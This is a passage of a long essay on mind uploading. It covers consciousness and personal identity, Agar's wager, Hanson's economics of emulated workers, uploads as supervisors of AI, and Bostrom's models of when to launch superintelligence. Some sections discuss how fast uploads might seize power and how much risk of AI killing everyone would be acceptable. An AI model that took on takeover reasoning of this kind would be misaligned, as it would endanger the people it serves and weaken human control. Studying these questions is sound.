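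These objections describe how biology might matter, but so far none of them identifies a process that consciousness needs and a computer can't reproduce. To answer the replacement argument, a biological theorist has to reject one of its steps. The best one to reject is the first, on the grounds that a neuron is a living cell and nothing could do everything it does without being alive. That claim is partly empirical, and work on brain emulation may eventually test it. A theorist who accepts the first step has to accept that consciousness could vanish or fade with no outward sign.

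In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 people for *Futures with Digital Minds* how likely it is that a computer system could, in principle, have experiences. The respondents were 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research or policy, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, 7 professional forecasters, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. Among the 66 who answered, the median probability was 90%, the mean was 86.4%, and the most common answer was 100%.

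Caviola and Saad recruited partly through groups that study digital minds, and warn that their sample probably contains too many people who find digital minds plausible or important. The respondents' reasons included familiar ones, such as the gradual replacement argument. Sceptics replied that experience might need a biological substrate, or that carbon and silicon might differ in a way that matters. The result is good evidence that people who work on the topic and related fields find the arguments convincing, but it adds little to the arguments themselves.

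The 90% is also not the probability that a particular upload would be conscious, since some computer might be capable of experience while a poor emulation on ordinary chips was not. Respondents did rate brain simulations as the type of system most likely to be capable of experience in principle, but they expected the first digital minds to be based on machine learning.

### Four things that might happen to Dave

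Even if an upload would be conscious, it doesn't follow that it would be the same person as the original. Chalmers illustrates this with a molecule-for-molecule twin of himself. The twin would have the same kinds of experience, but if somebody killed Chalmers, he would be dead even though the twin lived on. Philosophers call the two qualitatively identical, because they have the same qualities, but not numerically identical, because there are two of them.

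Theories of personal identity differ on what has to continue for a person to survive. Biological theories require the survival of a living brain or body. Psychological theories require the right sort of continuity between mental states, for instance through memory. On a closest-continuer theory, a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them, if the relation is close enough.

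Four ways of uploading Dave, the man in Chalmers's examples, show the differences. In the first, a scanner destroys Dave's brain and a computer runs the emulation. In the second, the scanner leaves him unharmed, so there are two people, BioDave and DigiDave. In the third, the scanner destroys his brain and two computers each run a copy. In the fourth, surgeons replace 1% of his brain each month with parts that work the same way, until nothing biological is left after 100 months. They would have to replace about 330 of his 86 billion neurons every second.

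The table assumes that the uploads are conscious:

| Procedure | Biological theory | Psychological theory | Closest-continuer theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan destroys the brain, one upload | Dave dies | Dave survives | Dave survives |
| Scan leaves the brain unharmed | BioDave is Dave | both have a claim to be Dave | BioDave is Dave |
| Scan destroys the brain, two uploads | Dave dies | both have a claim to be Dave | a tie, so perhaps neither is Dave |
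| 1% of the brain replaced each month | Dave dies at some point | Dave survives | Dave survives |

### The pessimistic argument and Parfit's reply

Chalmers's argument for pessimism starts with a scan that creates an upload, DigiDave, without harming the biological original, BioDave. BioDave goes home to Dave's house and friends, and it is natural to think that he is Dave and DigiDave is not. But DigiDave would be exactly the same if the scan had destroyed the brain, and it is hard to see how destroying it could turn him into Dave. If it couldn't, a destructive scan kills Dave and creates somebody like him.

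A closest-continuer theorist replies that destroying the brain does make a difference, because it removes the better candidate for being Dave. The drawback is that whether Dave survives in the computer then depends on something outside it. If a technician in another room forgot to destroy the brain, DigiDave would not be Dave, even though DigiDave himself would be no different.

An optimist could instead insist that DigiDave is Dave even after the harmless scan. But BioDave has at least as good a claim, and if both are Dave, they must be the same person. This is hard to accept, since one could be drinking coffee in the garden while the other explored a virtual city.

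The philosopher Derek Parfit offered a solution, which Chalmers applies to uploading. Parfit considered the two halves of a person's brain surviving in two different bodies, each with many of the original's characteristics. The person can't be identical to both. Yet if only one half had survived, we would probably say that the person had lived, and the survival of the other half can hardly make the outcome a failure. Parfit concluded that we should care about a particular kind of psychological connection rather than identity, and this connection can hold between one person and two successors. Dave could then have everything worth wanting from survival in both BioDave and DigiDave, or in two digital copies, without being identical to either.

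Practical Ethics notes that about one early embryo in 200 splits naturally into identical twins, and neither twin is numerically identical to the original embryo. But an embryo has no memories or plans, so twinning doesn't show whether splitting a person would preserve what they care about.

Parfit's claim is harder to accept after the scan than before it. Suppose the clinic scans Dave on Monday, sends him home, and tells him on Tuesday that it is about to kill him but that DigiDave is doing well. On Parfit's view, Dave should find this almost as good as ordinary survival, because DigiDave lacks only his last day. Most people would not be reassured. They may be wrong about what matters, or their fear may be evidence that Parfit left something out. His view also doesn't settle who would own Dave's house, since both successors would have the same connection to the man who bought it.

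### The optimistic argument

Chalmers's argument for optimism starts with gradual replacement. He imagines that electronic parts replace 1% of Dave's brain each month. If Dave survives the first replacement, and the same applies to every later one, then the fully electronic Dave at the end is still Dave. Anyone who denies this has to say that some small replacement kills him. If the replacements were small enough, the critic would have to claim that changing one neuron could kill a person, even though people lose neurons all the time.

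This is a slippery-slope argument, and such arguments can go wrong. Taking one grain from a heap leaves a heap, but a million such steps leave nothing. A critic could say that survival comes in degrees and that Dave dies slowly. If 99% of him survived each month, for example, only about 37% would be left after 100 months (0.99^100). Chalmers replies that there is no clear reason to call the process a slow death, and that if it is one, the ordinary replacement of matter in our brains might be slowly killing us too. That comparison is imperfect because ordinary replacement keeps the brain alive and biological, which is what a biological theorist thinks Dave needs.

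He also gives an argument that doesn't depend on counting steps. Suppose Dave is awake throughout. Replacing a few neurons would not interrupt his stream of consciousness, so a single stream would run through the whole process. It is hard to imagine better evidence that a person has survived.

The argument then speeds up the replacement. If Dave would survive replacement over eight years, he should survive it over a few hours, and then over minutes or seconds. The limit of this series is instant replacement of the whole brain, and it is hard to see why the last reduction in time should kill him. If it doesn't, he can survive a destructive upload.

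A pessimist can answer that the intermediate stages are essential. Most people would call a ship the same ship after sailors replaced its planks one by one, but a replica built from scratch is a different ship. In gradual replacement, each state of Dave's brain directly produces the next, whereas a scan connects the old brain to the new one through a stored file, which a technician could copy or leave unused for a century.

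*The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (2015) questions whether we can justify judging gradual replacement and scan-and-copy differently. It separates identity from survival, noting that a child changes a great deal in becoming an adult, yet we don't think the child dies. Surgeons sometimes remove half of a patient's brain to treat epilepsy, and nobody says the patient only partly survived. These examples are good evidence that a person can survive large changes, but weaker evidence about scanning, because in both cases a living brain continues and nobody builds a second one.

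Chalmers thinks that splitting is the optimist's best reply to the case of the harmless scan, and that the missing intermediate stages are the pessimist's best reply to the argument from speed. He leans towards optimism but would hesitate before a destructive scan. He is confident that gradual uploading is the safest method, and would happily accept it if staying biological meant falling further and further behind.

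### Schneider's objection and the philosophers' vote

Schneider objects to the idea, which Ray Kurzweil has defended, that a person is a pattern. In The Humanist's *Mind & Self in the Transhumanist Age*, she accepts that an upload might share the original's personality, at least at first, but denies that it would be the same person. She says personality is important to who we are but "it isn't all we are". She also rejects the popular comparison of the mind to software.

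The case of two copies helps explain why. A pattern, like a novel, can exist in any number of places at once. If Dave were only a pattern, he would be in both computers, and one copy could die while Dave lived on in the other. This would be little comfort to the copy about to die. A defender of uploading can reply that Dave is a particular running process that has a pattern, and that a scan allows the process to continue. But that brings back the question of whether continuing through a file is the right kind of continuing, which Schneider's objection leaves open. Her objection therefore works better against the slogan that we are patterns than against Chalmers's gradual method.

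Nautilus sets out several of the views she discusses. One is that the self is an illusion. If so, the dispute is pointless, because there is no person to survive an upload, and presumably none who survives from one week to the next even without one.

Schneider has been less consistent about consciousness. She told Nautilus that an upload of the kind Kurzweil imagines wouldn't be conscious and wouldn't be you, so uploading would be "suicide". But in *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, an interview with Horgan, she treated whether chips can support consciousness as an open question, and said she suspects we can eventually find out.

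Bourget and Chalmers asked philosophers whether a person would survive having their brain replaced with a digital emulation. Of the roughly 1,000 who answered, 27.5% accepted or leaned towards the view that the person would survive, and 54.2% that the person would die. The remaining 18.4% gave other answers, which could include being undecided. The survey put this question to a random sixth of respondents, and most of the others who answered it had volunteered for extra questions, so people keen on surveys are probably overrepresented.

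The question also combined the two issues, since respondents could choose death because they thought the emulation would not be conscious or would be somebody else. A companion question about a teletransporter, which rebuilds the body from new matter, helps a little to separate them. On that question, 35.2% chose survival and 40.1% chose death. The teletransporter produces a living human, so doubts about conscious machines don't arise. Those doubts may partly explain why the share choosing death was 14 percentage points higher for uploading, though some respondents may just think a person has to be biological.

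Much of the disagreement follows from theories of personal identity. In the 2009 version of the survey, 67% of philosophers with a psychological view of identity said that a person survives teletransportation, compared with 12% of those with a biological view. A reader who is unsure which theory is right should be roughly as unsure whether a person would survive destructive uploading.

### Agar's wager

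Agar argues that a person with good alternatives should refuse to upload as long as these questions remain open. He calls this "Searle's Wager", after Pascal's argument that we should try to believe in God because the possible reward is infinite.

Someone who refuses to upload goes on living, with whatever medicine and enhancements a biological brain allows, whether Kurzweil or Searle is right about machines. If Kurzweil is right, someone who uploads and lets the clinic destroy their brain wakes up with a faster mind and no diseases. If Searle is right, that person is dead. Agar thinks that even someone who is 80% confident in Kurzweil should refuse, because the benefits of uploading don't justify a 20% chance of death.

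Unlike Pascal, he can't appeal to an infinite reward, so the result depends on the numbers. Let p be the probability that uploading kills you, R the value of the life you would have if you refused, and U the value of a successful upload. If death counts as zero, uploading has the higher expected value when

(1 − p) × U > R

If p is 20%, a successful upload has to be worth more than 1.25 times the life you already have. That is a fairly low threshold, so Agar also has to argue that the extra benefits of uploading would be worth much less to us than their size suggests. Most people prefer a one-in-ten chance of $1 million to a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, although the average payoff is the same, because the first million buys most of what they want. Similarly, a long healthy life with a better memory would satisfy most of our present desires, and few of us have plans that need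 a mind a million times faster. A radically enhanced mind might also stop caring about the things we value now. Agar suspects that parents would dread no longer caring about their children as much as being unable to protect them.

The 20% also covers only the risk that the upload isn't conscious. Suppose that someone is 80% confident of that, and 60% confident that a conscious upload would be the same person. Their chance of surviving is then 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%, and a successful upload has to be worth more than twice as much as refusing. The following table uses invented values, with a long and healthy biological life at 100:

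| Person | Value of refusing | Value of a successful upload | Expected value of uploading, 80% chance of survival | Expected value of uploading, 48% chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, modest hopes for uploading | 100 | 120 | 96 | 58 |
| Healthy, very high hopes for uploading | 100 | 300 | 240 | 144 |
| Dying, with weeks to live | 2 | 120 | 96 | 58 |

The wager works well for a healthy person with modest hopes, but it fails for one with very high hopes unless Agar can show that those hopes are mistaken. Someone who has always longed to think on a vastly larger scale may want different things than Agar does, and that isn't irrational. A better reason for such a person to refuse is that they can't reverse a destructive scan, but if they stay healthy, they can upload later, when the procedure is safer and philosophers may have learned more.

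A dying person has little to lose, so the wager favors uploading, and Agar accepts that uploading could be rational in such cases. He expects few such cases, because he thinks medicine will learn to keep extending life before anyone can upload a brain. Amodei's forecast similarly includes lifespans of 150 years but not uploading. But this order of events is a guess, and it doesn't help anyone whose disease remains incurable.

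The calculation also assumes that death is the worst outcome, but a conscious upload with a damaged mind might be worse off than dead. Suppose the dying person has an 80% chance of success, a 10% chance of death and a 10% chance of misery valued at −1,000. The expected value is 96 − 100, or −4, so even this person does better to refuse. If the upload is somebody else, that person suffers the misery, which is not a reason to go ahead. A dying person therefore needs some assurance about the quality of the emulation, as well as an answer to the philosophical questions.

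Enthusiasts reply that refusing to upload can also be fatal. In the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Killed by Bad Philosophy*, future generations look back in disbelief at grandparents who could have saved themselves but refused. This argument has force for people who would otherwise die soon, but little for Agar's healthy candidate, who has other ways to stay alive. It also assumes that uploading preserves the person, which is the point in dispute.

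Another reply is that people could upload gradually. Agar considers this the same bet, because at some point the electronics replace the brain as the main vehicle of the person's mind. He would accept electronic replacements for peripheral functions such as processing images, but would stop well before the parts responsible for conscious thought. Gradual replacement probably reduces the risk of becoming somebody else. But it produces the same electronic system as a scan does, so if such systems can't be conscious, it would still eventually end the person's consciousness.

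Early uploads might also provide evidence. Chalmers expects that once people see their friends behaving normally after partial uploads, doubting that those friends are conscious will come to seem faintly ridiculous. Agar agrees that uploads would insist they were conscious, perhaps sincerely, but points out that Searle would predict the same behaviour. He also considers a smaller test, in which surgeons replace only the part of the brain that does arithmetic and ask the patient whether multiplying feels any different. Even this might reveal nothing, because the patient would become aware of the answer in the same way whether neurons or a chip worked it out.

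Agar expected most philosophers of mind to reject Searle's argument, and he asked them to be modest enough to give it some weight. He was probably more cautious than he needed to be. More than half of the philosophers in a survey call uploading death, which makes a 20% risk look low, although the survey didn't measure how confident they were. On present evidence, refusing to upload is the sensible choice for a healthy person with a good life ahead, but the wager doesn't show that refusing is sensible for everyone or always will be.

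### Replicas trained on a person's words

A language model trained on someone's messages, diaries and recordings is much cheaper than an upload, but people may confuse the two. The model learns to produce the sort of thing the person would say, without any measurement of their brain.

Chalmers discusses a related but far more ambitious idea, which he calls reconstructive uploading. A superintelligent AI would combine brain scans, genetic material, video, writings and the memories of friends to work out how the person's brain was organised. Human brains share a lot of structure, so he thinks even limited records might reveal much of how a particular brain was organised. If the AI succeeded, the result would raise much the same questions as an upload from a scan. Optimists could compare a reconstructed Einstein to a man waking from a long coma, while pessimists would see at best a copy. Training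 an ordinary language model doesn't involve this kind of reconstruction, because it rewards predicting the words, whatever process in the brain produced them.

Even if the model's answers matched the person's perfectly, a biological theorist would not accept this as evidence of consciousness, and a functionalist shouldn't be satisfied either. Functionalism concerns how a system is organised inside, and systems with very different organisations can give the same answers. The gradual replacement argument doesn't help, since nobody has replaced the parts of a brain with parts that do the same job. A replica might be conscious for some other reason, but its resemblance to a particular person would not be evidence that it is.

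The replica's testimony is very weak evidence about whether it is conscious. A model that has learned from the diaries of a woman who describes her feelings will describe feelings too, about as reliably whether or not it has any. Caviola and Saad's respondents expected only a minority of AI systems without experience to claim systematically that they have it. A replica would be an obvious candidate for that minority, because its developers trained it to talk like a conscious person.

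Matching a person's answers is also a poor test of identity. Two companies could each train a model on the same woman's diaries, and both models could match her answers equally well, but they would still be two separate models. She could also still be alive. And a person can survive without matching their earlier answers, since most people at sixty would disagree with much of what they said at twenty.

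Even on a psychological theory of personal identity, a later person's memories have to come from the earlier person's experiences in the right way. The woman remembers her wedding because she was there and the day changed her brain, whereas the replica can describe it because she wrote about it in her diaries. A biographer could answer many of the same questions from those diaries, and nobody would think the biographer had become her.

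## What a society of uploaded people would be like

Suppose uploading works, and the uploads are conscious and are the same people whose brains were scanned. Their society would still be very different from ours, because each of them would be a computer file. Anyone with access to the file could copy it, producing two people who share every memory up to that moment and then become different. An upload could live a month in a day on a fast enough computer, or save money by running so slowly that a day of its life takes a month. A stored copy could replace someone whose computer had burned down, or be kept unused for a century. Someone who understood the file well enough could also edit it.

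### Karnofsky's digital people

*Digital people would be an even bigger deal* (Karnofsky, 2021) gives the hopeful case. Its "digital people" are mainly uploads, but also include any software that has human abilities and deserves human rights. If they controlled their own surroundings, they would never have to go hungry, fall ill or grow old. The designers of a virtual world could even prevent violence by omitting the signals that make a punch hurt. Digital people would still have to pay for computing power, so they wouldn't be entirely free of material need.

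He also expects much faster growth and research. The economy has doubled every few decades over the last century, and he thinks it could double every year or month if skilled people could be duplicated. Social science would have more scientists and better experiments. To find out whether meditation helps people, psychologists now have to recruit a large group, assign half to meditate, and hope the other differences between the halves cancel out. An upload could instead copy itself, have the copy meditate for several years at high speed, and then compare the copy with the original. Because the two were identical at the start, any difference must come from what happened afterwards.

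That is a cleaner comparison than psychologists can make today, but the two lives would differ in many ways besides meditation, and one person's result might not apply to anyone else. The experiment also needs a copy willing to spend years as the test subject. Karnofsky suggests copies might agree because they share the original's aims, or in return for a comfortable retirement.

Karnofsky's main worry is that such a society could become impossible to change ("lock-in"). Suppose a community of uploads has an authoritarian leader who doesn't age and controls the software that everyone lives in. The leader could program the virtual world to block any action that threatened the regime, or to return everything to an earlier state. Outsiders could still hack or destroy the computer, but if uploads had spread through the galaxy, it might be light years from anyone who cared. Karnofsky adds that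 a wise society could use the same methods to prevent any dictator from ever taking power. He concludes that a world of digital people could be very good or very bad, and that how it begins could determine which.

A perfect lock-in would be hard to build. The programmers would have to foresee every way that power could shift, including ones that looked harmless, and somebody would have to keep repairing the hardware. But even a temporary regime could be terrible, especially if its subjects experienced centuries in a few calendar years. Permanent protection of rights would also preserve any mistakes its designers had made.

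### How copying would lower wages

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) reaches a less comfortable picture by asking what uploads would earn. He imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer and has no strong feelings about whether more people like her exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, which would need no childhood or law school and could start work immediately. She might reasonably agree if the copy could earn enough for a life worth living. If legal fees were high, the copy could borrow the money for its own computer and repay it.

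The new copy adds to the supply of lawyers, so fees fall a little. But another copy is still worthwhile as long as

w > h + m

where w is the hourly wage, h is the hourly cost of the computer, and m is the least that a copy would accept on top of that. Copying therefore continues until the wage is close to h + m. Most lawyers could refuse to take part and it would make little difference, because a few willing ones could fill the whole profession with copies. If those few accepted very different minimums, the one with the lowest would set the wage.

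Hanson expanded this argument into a book, *The Age of Em* ("em" is short for emulation), which the economist Bryan Caplan criticised at length for Econlib (2016). In Hanson's account, talent would no longer earn higher pay. In a passage that Econlib quotes, he writes that even the most skilled uploads could be as plentiful as any others, so employers would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do now. Wages would become more equal, though wealth might not.

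The argument assumes that copies are cheap, and at first they would not be. On the earlier estimate of 20,000 chips at $2 an hour each, an upload costs $40,000 an hour. To compete with a worker paid $100 an hour, it would have to become 400 times cheaper. That takes between eight and nine halvings, or about 17 years if the cost halves every two years. The result depends heavily on how fast computing gets cheaper:

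| Cost halves every | Time to match a worker paid $100 an hour | Time to match a worker paid $1,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| year | 9 years | 5 years |
| 2 years | 17 years | 11 years |
| 4 years | 35 years | 21 years |

These figures assume that the upload thinks at human speed and works whenever its computer is running. An upload that worked eight hours a day but ran for 24 would cost three times as much per working hour, which adds about three years to the 17. Employers could avoid this extra cost, at least for jobs that don't carry over from one day to the next. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) gives the example of a surgeon who gets one good night's sleep and is then copied. The copy operates until it tires, then the hospital deletes it and starts another copy of the rested surgeon.

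Once an upload cost no more to run than a human worker's wage, wages would fall with the cost of hardware. If that cost kept halving every two years, the computer would go from $100 an hour to about $3 in another ten years. The first uploads would be expensive if AI made them possible in the early 2030s. But if they arrived in the late 2040s, as Schons expects, their computers might already cost less than many workers' wages, and wages could start falling almost at once. Hanson similarly argued in 1994 that delaying uploads would make their eventual arrival more sudden.

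### Whether uploads would have any work

Hanson's scenario depends on human minds remaining valuable at work, so in 1994 he assumed that uploading would come before human-level AI. In the book he relied on informal conversations with AI researchers, who told him that their fields had covered only 5–10% of the distance to human intelligence in twenty years. At that rate, the rest would take centuries. Slate Star Codex objected that he had set aside large surveys of AI researchers, who expected human-level AI much sooner, and had not asked any neuroscientists when brain scanning would be ready. Progress in AI since then makes it look unlikely that uploading will come first, though Hanson was still presenting the scenario in a 2026 talk.

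On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that no single team is likely to invent AI that can do everything, so there should still be jobs for uploads whenever they appear. He thinks his scenario would remain relevant even if uploads earned only 10% of the world's income. This is reasonable if some valuable work needs a human mind. But the 20,000 chips that run one upload could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, at 8 to 16 chips each, so that work would have to be something AI does very badly.

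Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* applies the wage argument to AI workers, whose numbers could grow much faster than the supply of things like railways. As more workers share the same railways and factories, each additional worker adds less output, and wages fall. If AI could do a lawyer's work for less than the cost of running an upload, an uploaded lawyer couldn't earn enough to pay for her computer. She would have to live on savings or someone else's generosity. Uploads might then live more like retirees than like the hard-working people Hanson describes.

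Uploads could at least retire on small savings by running more slowly. Slate Star Codex gives an example in which a year at normal speed costs $100 and an upload has saved only $10. Invested at 1%, the $10 earns ten cents a year, which pays for running at a thousandth of normal speed. The upload could live on this income indefinitely, but would experience only about a week every twenty years, while the world outside became unrecognisable.

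### Hanson's defence and its critics

If uploads worked for a living, employers would choose carefully whom to copy. Hanson told Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that most uploads would descend from "a few hundred humans", those most productive in the new economy. He expects investors to look for capable people with extreme and adaptable values, who would work for very little and still be glad to be alive. Uploads who saw the end of a short-lived copy as no worse than forgetting a party would get more work than those who saw it as death. Raising children would be a poor investment, since copying a trained adult would be much cheaper. Hanson expects selection over many rounds of copying to remove any spending on comforts that doesn't pay for itself in higher productivity.

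Hanson does not think this is clearly bad, though many readers find it horrifying. Poor uploads would not experience most of what makes poverty miserable today. They need not be hungry, ill, dirty or in pain, and they could have excellent entertainment when they weren't working. Nearly everyone around them would be poor too, so they would feel less shame about it. Most would be copies of people who enjoy hard work. Hanson also points out that our ancestors would have disliked much about our lives, and he asks readers to see the new era as the people living in it would. He has said it sounds good to him to add trillions of uploads with lives worth living to the billions of people who would exist anyway.

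This last argument depends on the view that creating more worthwhile lives makes the world better. On a person-affecting view, which counts only those who will exist whatever we choose, the trillions of extra lives are no reason to create the new society. Hanson has a better reply to people who doubt that uploads matter at all. In Econlib's *Robin’s answers to my three questions* (2016), he calls it bizarre to make moral value depend on which atoms a creature is made of.

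Caplan thinks Hanson's reassurances often backfire. Hanson notes that nearly all animals, and nearly all humans until a few centuries ago, lived at subsistence level. Caplan answers that hearing this wouldn't make any parent feel better about a child's future poverty. He also asks why employers wouldn't threaten uploads with pain. Hanson answers that employers in advanced industries hardly ever use pain now, which suggests that it doesn't motivate skilled workers well. But Caplan points out that today's workers would quit if threatened. Stalin's nuclear scientists couldn't quit, and fear of execution motivated them powerfully. Hanson's optimism therefore depends on uploads being free to leave, and a copy who owes money for its own computer may not be.

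Slate Star Codex is more worried about employers editing uploads' minds. An employer might give an upload the equivalent of a stimulant drug that acts only on the part of the brain where it helps, with no body to suffer side effects. If employers could also control the brain's reward system, a worker might never want to think about anything except the task. Such workers would report being happy, and someone who valued only pleasure would have little to object to. The review compares this to *Brave New World*, whose citizens are also well fed and employed, and argues that we value more than pleasure. On this view, a worker's contentment is weak evidence of a good life when an employer has chosen or installed it.

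### Whoever runs the computer

An upload would depend on the owner of its computer far more than a tenant depends on a landlord. The owner could switch the upload off, change its memories or confine it to a virtual room with no exit. Torture would leave no physical evidence. Hanson warned in 1994 that the theft of even one copy of an upload might lead to millions of illegal copies, forced by torture to work in hidden places. Karnofsky fears similar abuse if server owners may run anything on their servers.

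Even consent would become less reliable. An owner could make a thousand copies of an upload, try a different sales pitch on each, and use the most successful one on the original. The original would hear only that pitch and might freely accept the offer. Hanson notes that experimenters could similarly keep trying to change an upload's values, starting again from an identical copy each time.

In Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ*, a companion to his essay, Karnofsky imagines laws that would prevent the worst of this. Uploads would be legal persons rather than the property of the server's owner. Nobody could significantly change an upload's surroundings without its consent, and the owner would have to stop running any upload that asked to be stopped. Each upload would begin with some money and a prepaid contract guaranteeing that it could run until at least 100 years after the birth of the person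 it was copied from.

The contract would be a serious obstacle for early uploads. For someone scanned at 30, it would have to cover 70 years. At a constant $40,000 an hour, this would cost about $25 billion. If costs halved every two years, the total would be about $1 billion, most of it for the first few years. Governments would be under pressure to accept shorter contracts, and an upload whose contract ran out could die for lack of money. Even in Karnofsky's version, the owner may stop running people once their contracts end.

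Enforcement would be even harder. The right to stop would not help a stolen copy that nobody knows about, or one whose owner has edited out the wish to stop. Inspectors could probably find an illegal upload while it needed 20,000 chips, because few buildings hold that many. If better hardware cut the number to 50, the chips might fit in a cupboard. So the hardware improvements that would let ordinary people afford uploading would also make abuse much easier to hide.

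Hanson suggests technical protection, such as strong encryption and physical "skulls" that destroy the upload inside if anyone breaks in. These would help against thieves but would be less useful against the company that makes the skull. They also conflict with keeping backups, which would lower an upload's risk of death but raise its risk of captivity, since each backup is another copy to steal.

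### Uploads as a safer route than AI

Some people favour uploading because they think it would be safer than building superintelligence from scratch. AI developers have to train human values into a system and can't be sure they have succeeded, whereas an accurate emulation of a kind and sensible person would have that person's values from the start. Supporters propose copying trusted people to supervise AI development, or gradually enhancing an upload until it becomes superintelligent. A more modest idea is to study an upload as a working example of human values.

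Hanson gives a separate reason to expect peace between uploads and everyone else. Short people could kill all the tall people tonight, he argues, but they don't, partly because some of their best friends are tall and partly because another group might be next. He thinks uploads who shared our banks, laws and friendships would have similar reasons to leave us alone, so he opposes segregating them or treating them as property.

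Caplan replies that uploads' speed raises the risk. If uploads lived through a hundred generations in one human year, and each generation had just a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance over the year would be 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%. This calculation assumes that each generation's risk is independent, but a long peace might well make the next generation more peaceful. It also assumes that uploads run thousands of times faster than people, which hardware like today's couldn't achieve. Caplan doesn't expect a revolt, because he thinks employers would copy only the most docile people.

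But docile uploads would be safe because of how employers had selected them, not because they were human, and the same selection would make them less representative of human values in general. Editing has a similar effect. Small chemical changes in the brain can alter mood and judgement, so making someone superintelligent could change their values in unintended ways. Even an unedited human is not automatically trustworthy, since people have often abused far less power than a fast, copyable mind would have.

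Early emulations might not have the original person's values. Hanson expected emulations with errors in details such as hormones to go mad or attempt suicide. Slightly wrong learning rules could instead make an emulation drift slowly, which would be harder to detect. Relying on that emulation to supervise AI would be risky because its judgment could have changed in unknown ways.

Another risk is that research on uploading would speed up AI. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* notes that neuroscience advances both. Researchers who learned how a piece of cortex works might build a new kind of AI from it long before they could emulate a particular person. This objection would have been more serious twenty years ago. Artificial neural networks began as an idea from biology, but most of the recent advances in AI came from engineering and mathematics, so brain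 research probably wouldn't speed it up much now.

The larger problem is that there would be too few uploads, too late. *AI 2027*, a scenario forecast, projects that the world will have AI chips equivalent to about 40 million H100s by the end of 2026 and 100 million by the end of 2027. At 20,000 chips per upload, all of these chips together could run 2,000 uploads in the first case and 5,000 in the second. One percent of them could run 20 and 50. Even at five times human speed, which is about as fast as this hardware could go, 50 uploads would only do the work of 250 people, and an AI company could hire 250 trustworthy people today.

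These numbers would grow as hardware improved, but AI would benefit from the same hardware. So the safety argument works best if governments stop companies and countries from developing more powerful AI until uploads catch up. That might take only a year or two if AI was already advanced enough to do most of the research, and several decades if it wasn't. Meanwhile, no company or country could improve its AI systems, even though they were already cheaper and more useful than any upload.

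## Whether saving lives justifies hurrying

If advanced AI could cure the diseases that people are dying of now, holding it back for years would lead to more deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap for brain emulation and is best known for his warnings about superintelligence, tries to work out how much this should matter. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He thinks this is a better comparison than the common one with Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play roulette is safe, while about 170,000 people already die every day and everyone now alive will eventually die too.

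### The simple case for launching

Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, counting only people who already exist. He assumes they have 40 years left on average, because global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He also assumes a successful superintelligence would cut everyone's annual chance of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate, people would live roughly another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

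Let x be the probability that launching superintelligence immediately kills everybody. Compared with never launching it, launching now raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. The inequality has the same form as Agar's wager about uploading, but uses years of life instead of Agar's broader idea of value.

The threshold depends heavily on how well the medicine works. If people gained only 20 years, so that they had 60 left, it would fall to 1 − 40/60, or 33%. Amodei's hope of a 150-year lifespan would leave the average person about 120 years and put the threshold in between. Bostrom also considers the possibility that life would be better as well as longer:

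| Years left after success | Highest acceptable risk, life as good as now | Highest acceptable risk, life twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 33% | 67% |
| 120 | 67% | 83% |
| 1,400 | 97% | 99% |

These are risks that everyone dies. Bostrom notes that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might leave some people alive, in which case an even higher chance of building one could be acceptable. But the calculation leaves out outcomes worse than death, such as the permanent dictatorships Karnofsky fears, and including them would lower the acceptable levels of risk.

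The 97% figure comes from comparing launching superintelligence today with giving it up forever, but nobody has to choose between those two options.

### Waiting for a safer operation

Bostrom's main models are about how long to delay a launch, as a patient can sometimes wait for a better surgeon. Suppose safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. Let p be the current risk that a launch kills everyone, r the rate at which that risk is falling, m the yearly chance of dying before the launch, and n the yearly chance of dying after a successful one.

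Waiting another year lowers the risk by about r × p. It also brings a chance, m × (1 − p), of dying in the meantime and missing a launch that would have gone well. The year of ordinary life spent waiting is worth a little too, about one part in 1,400 of the prize, which happens to equal n. So waiting is worthwhile as long as r × p is greater than m × (1 − p) − n, or

p > (m − n) ÷ (m + r)

Bostrom sets m at 1/40, or 2.5%. If safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and the right-hand side is about 19%. Starting from a 50% risk, the best plan is to wait 9.4 years, until the risk has fallen to 19%, and then launch.

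An earlier launch is better when safety research is either very slow or very fast. With a starting risk of 50%, people should launch at once if research removes only 1% of the risk each year, because waiting would make the launch little safer. If research removes 50% a year, they should wait 3.9 years. If it removes 90%, they should wait only 1.7 years, because most of the risk is soon gone. The best wait is longest when research proceeds at a pace between these extremes, or when the starting risk is very high.

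Bostrom then adds three complications. He discounts the future by 3% a year, so that a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year today. He assumes that life after success is twice as good. He also assumes that people value each extra year less than the one before, using a curve that health economists have fitted to people's choices. The delays below come from the tables in the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the other two columns follow from his formulas. The last two columns assume a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year.

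| Assumptions, each added to the last | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching | Best delay | Risk left at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 97% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Future discounted by 3% a year | 44% | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Life after success twice as good | 72% | 6.7 years | 25% |
| Each extra year worth less | 61% | 8.4 years | 21% |

Discounting alone cuts the 97% figure to 44%, so the higher figure depends on valuing the distant future as much as next year. The best delay changes much less, which supports Bostrom's claim that waits of several years are usually enough. But the best delay depends heavily on the pace of safety research, which nobody knows how to measure. In every row, people would launch while the chance of killing everyone was still at least one in seven.

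### What a year's delay costs

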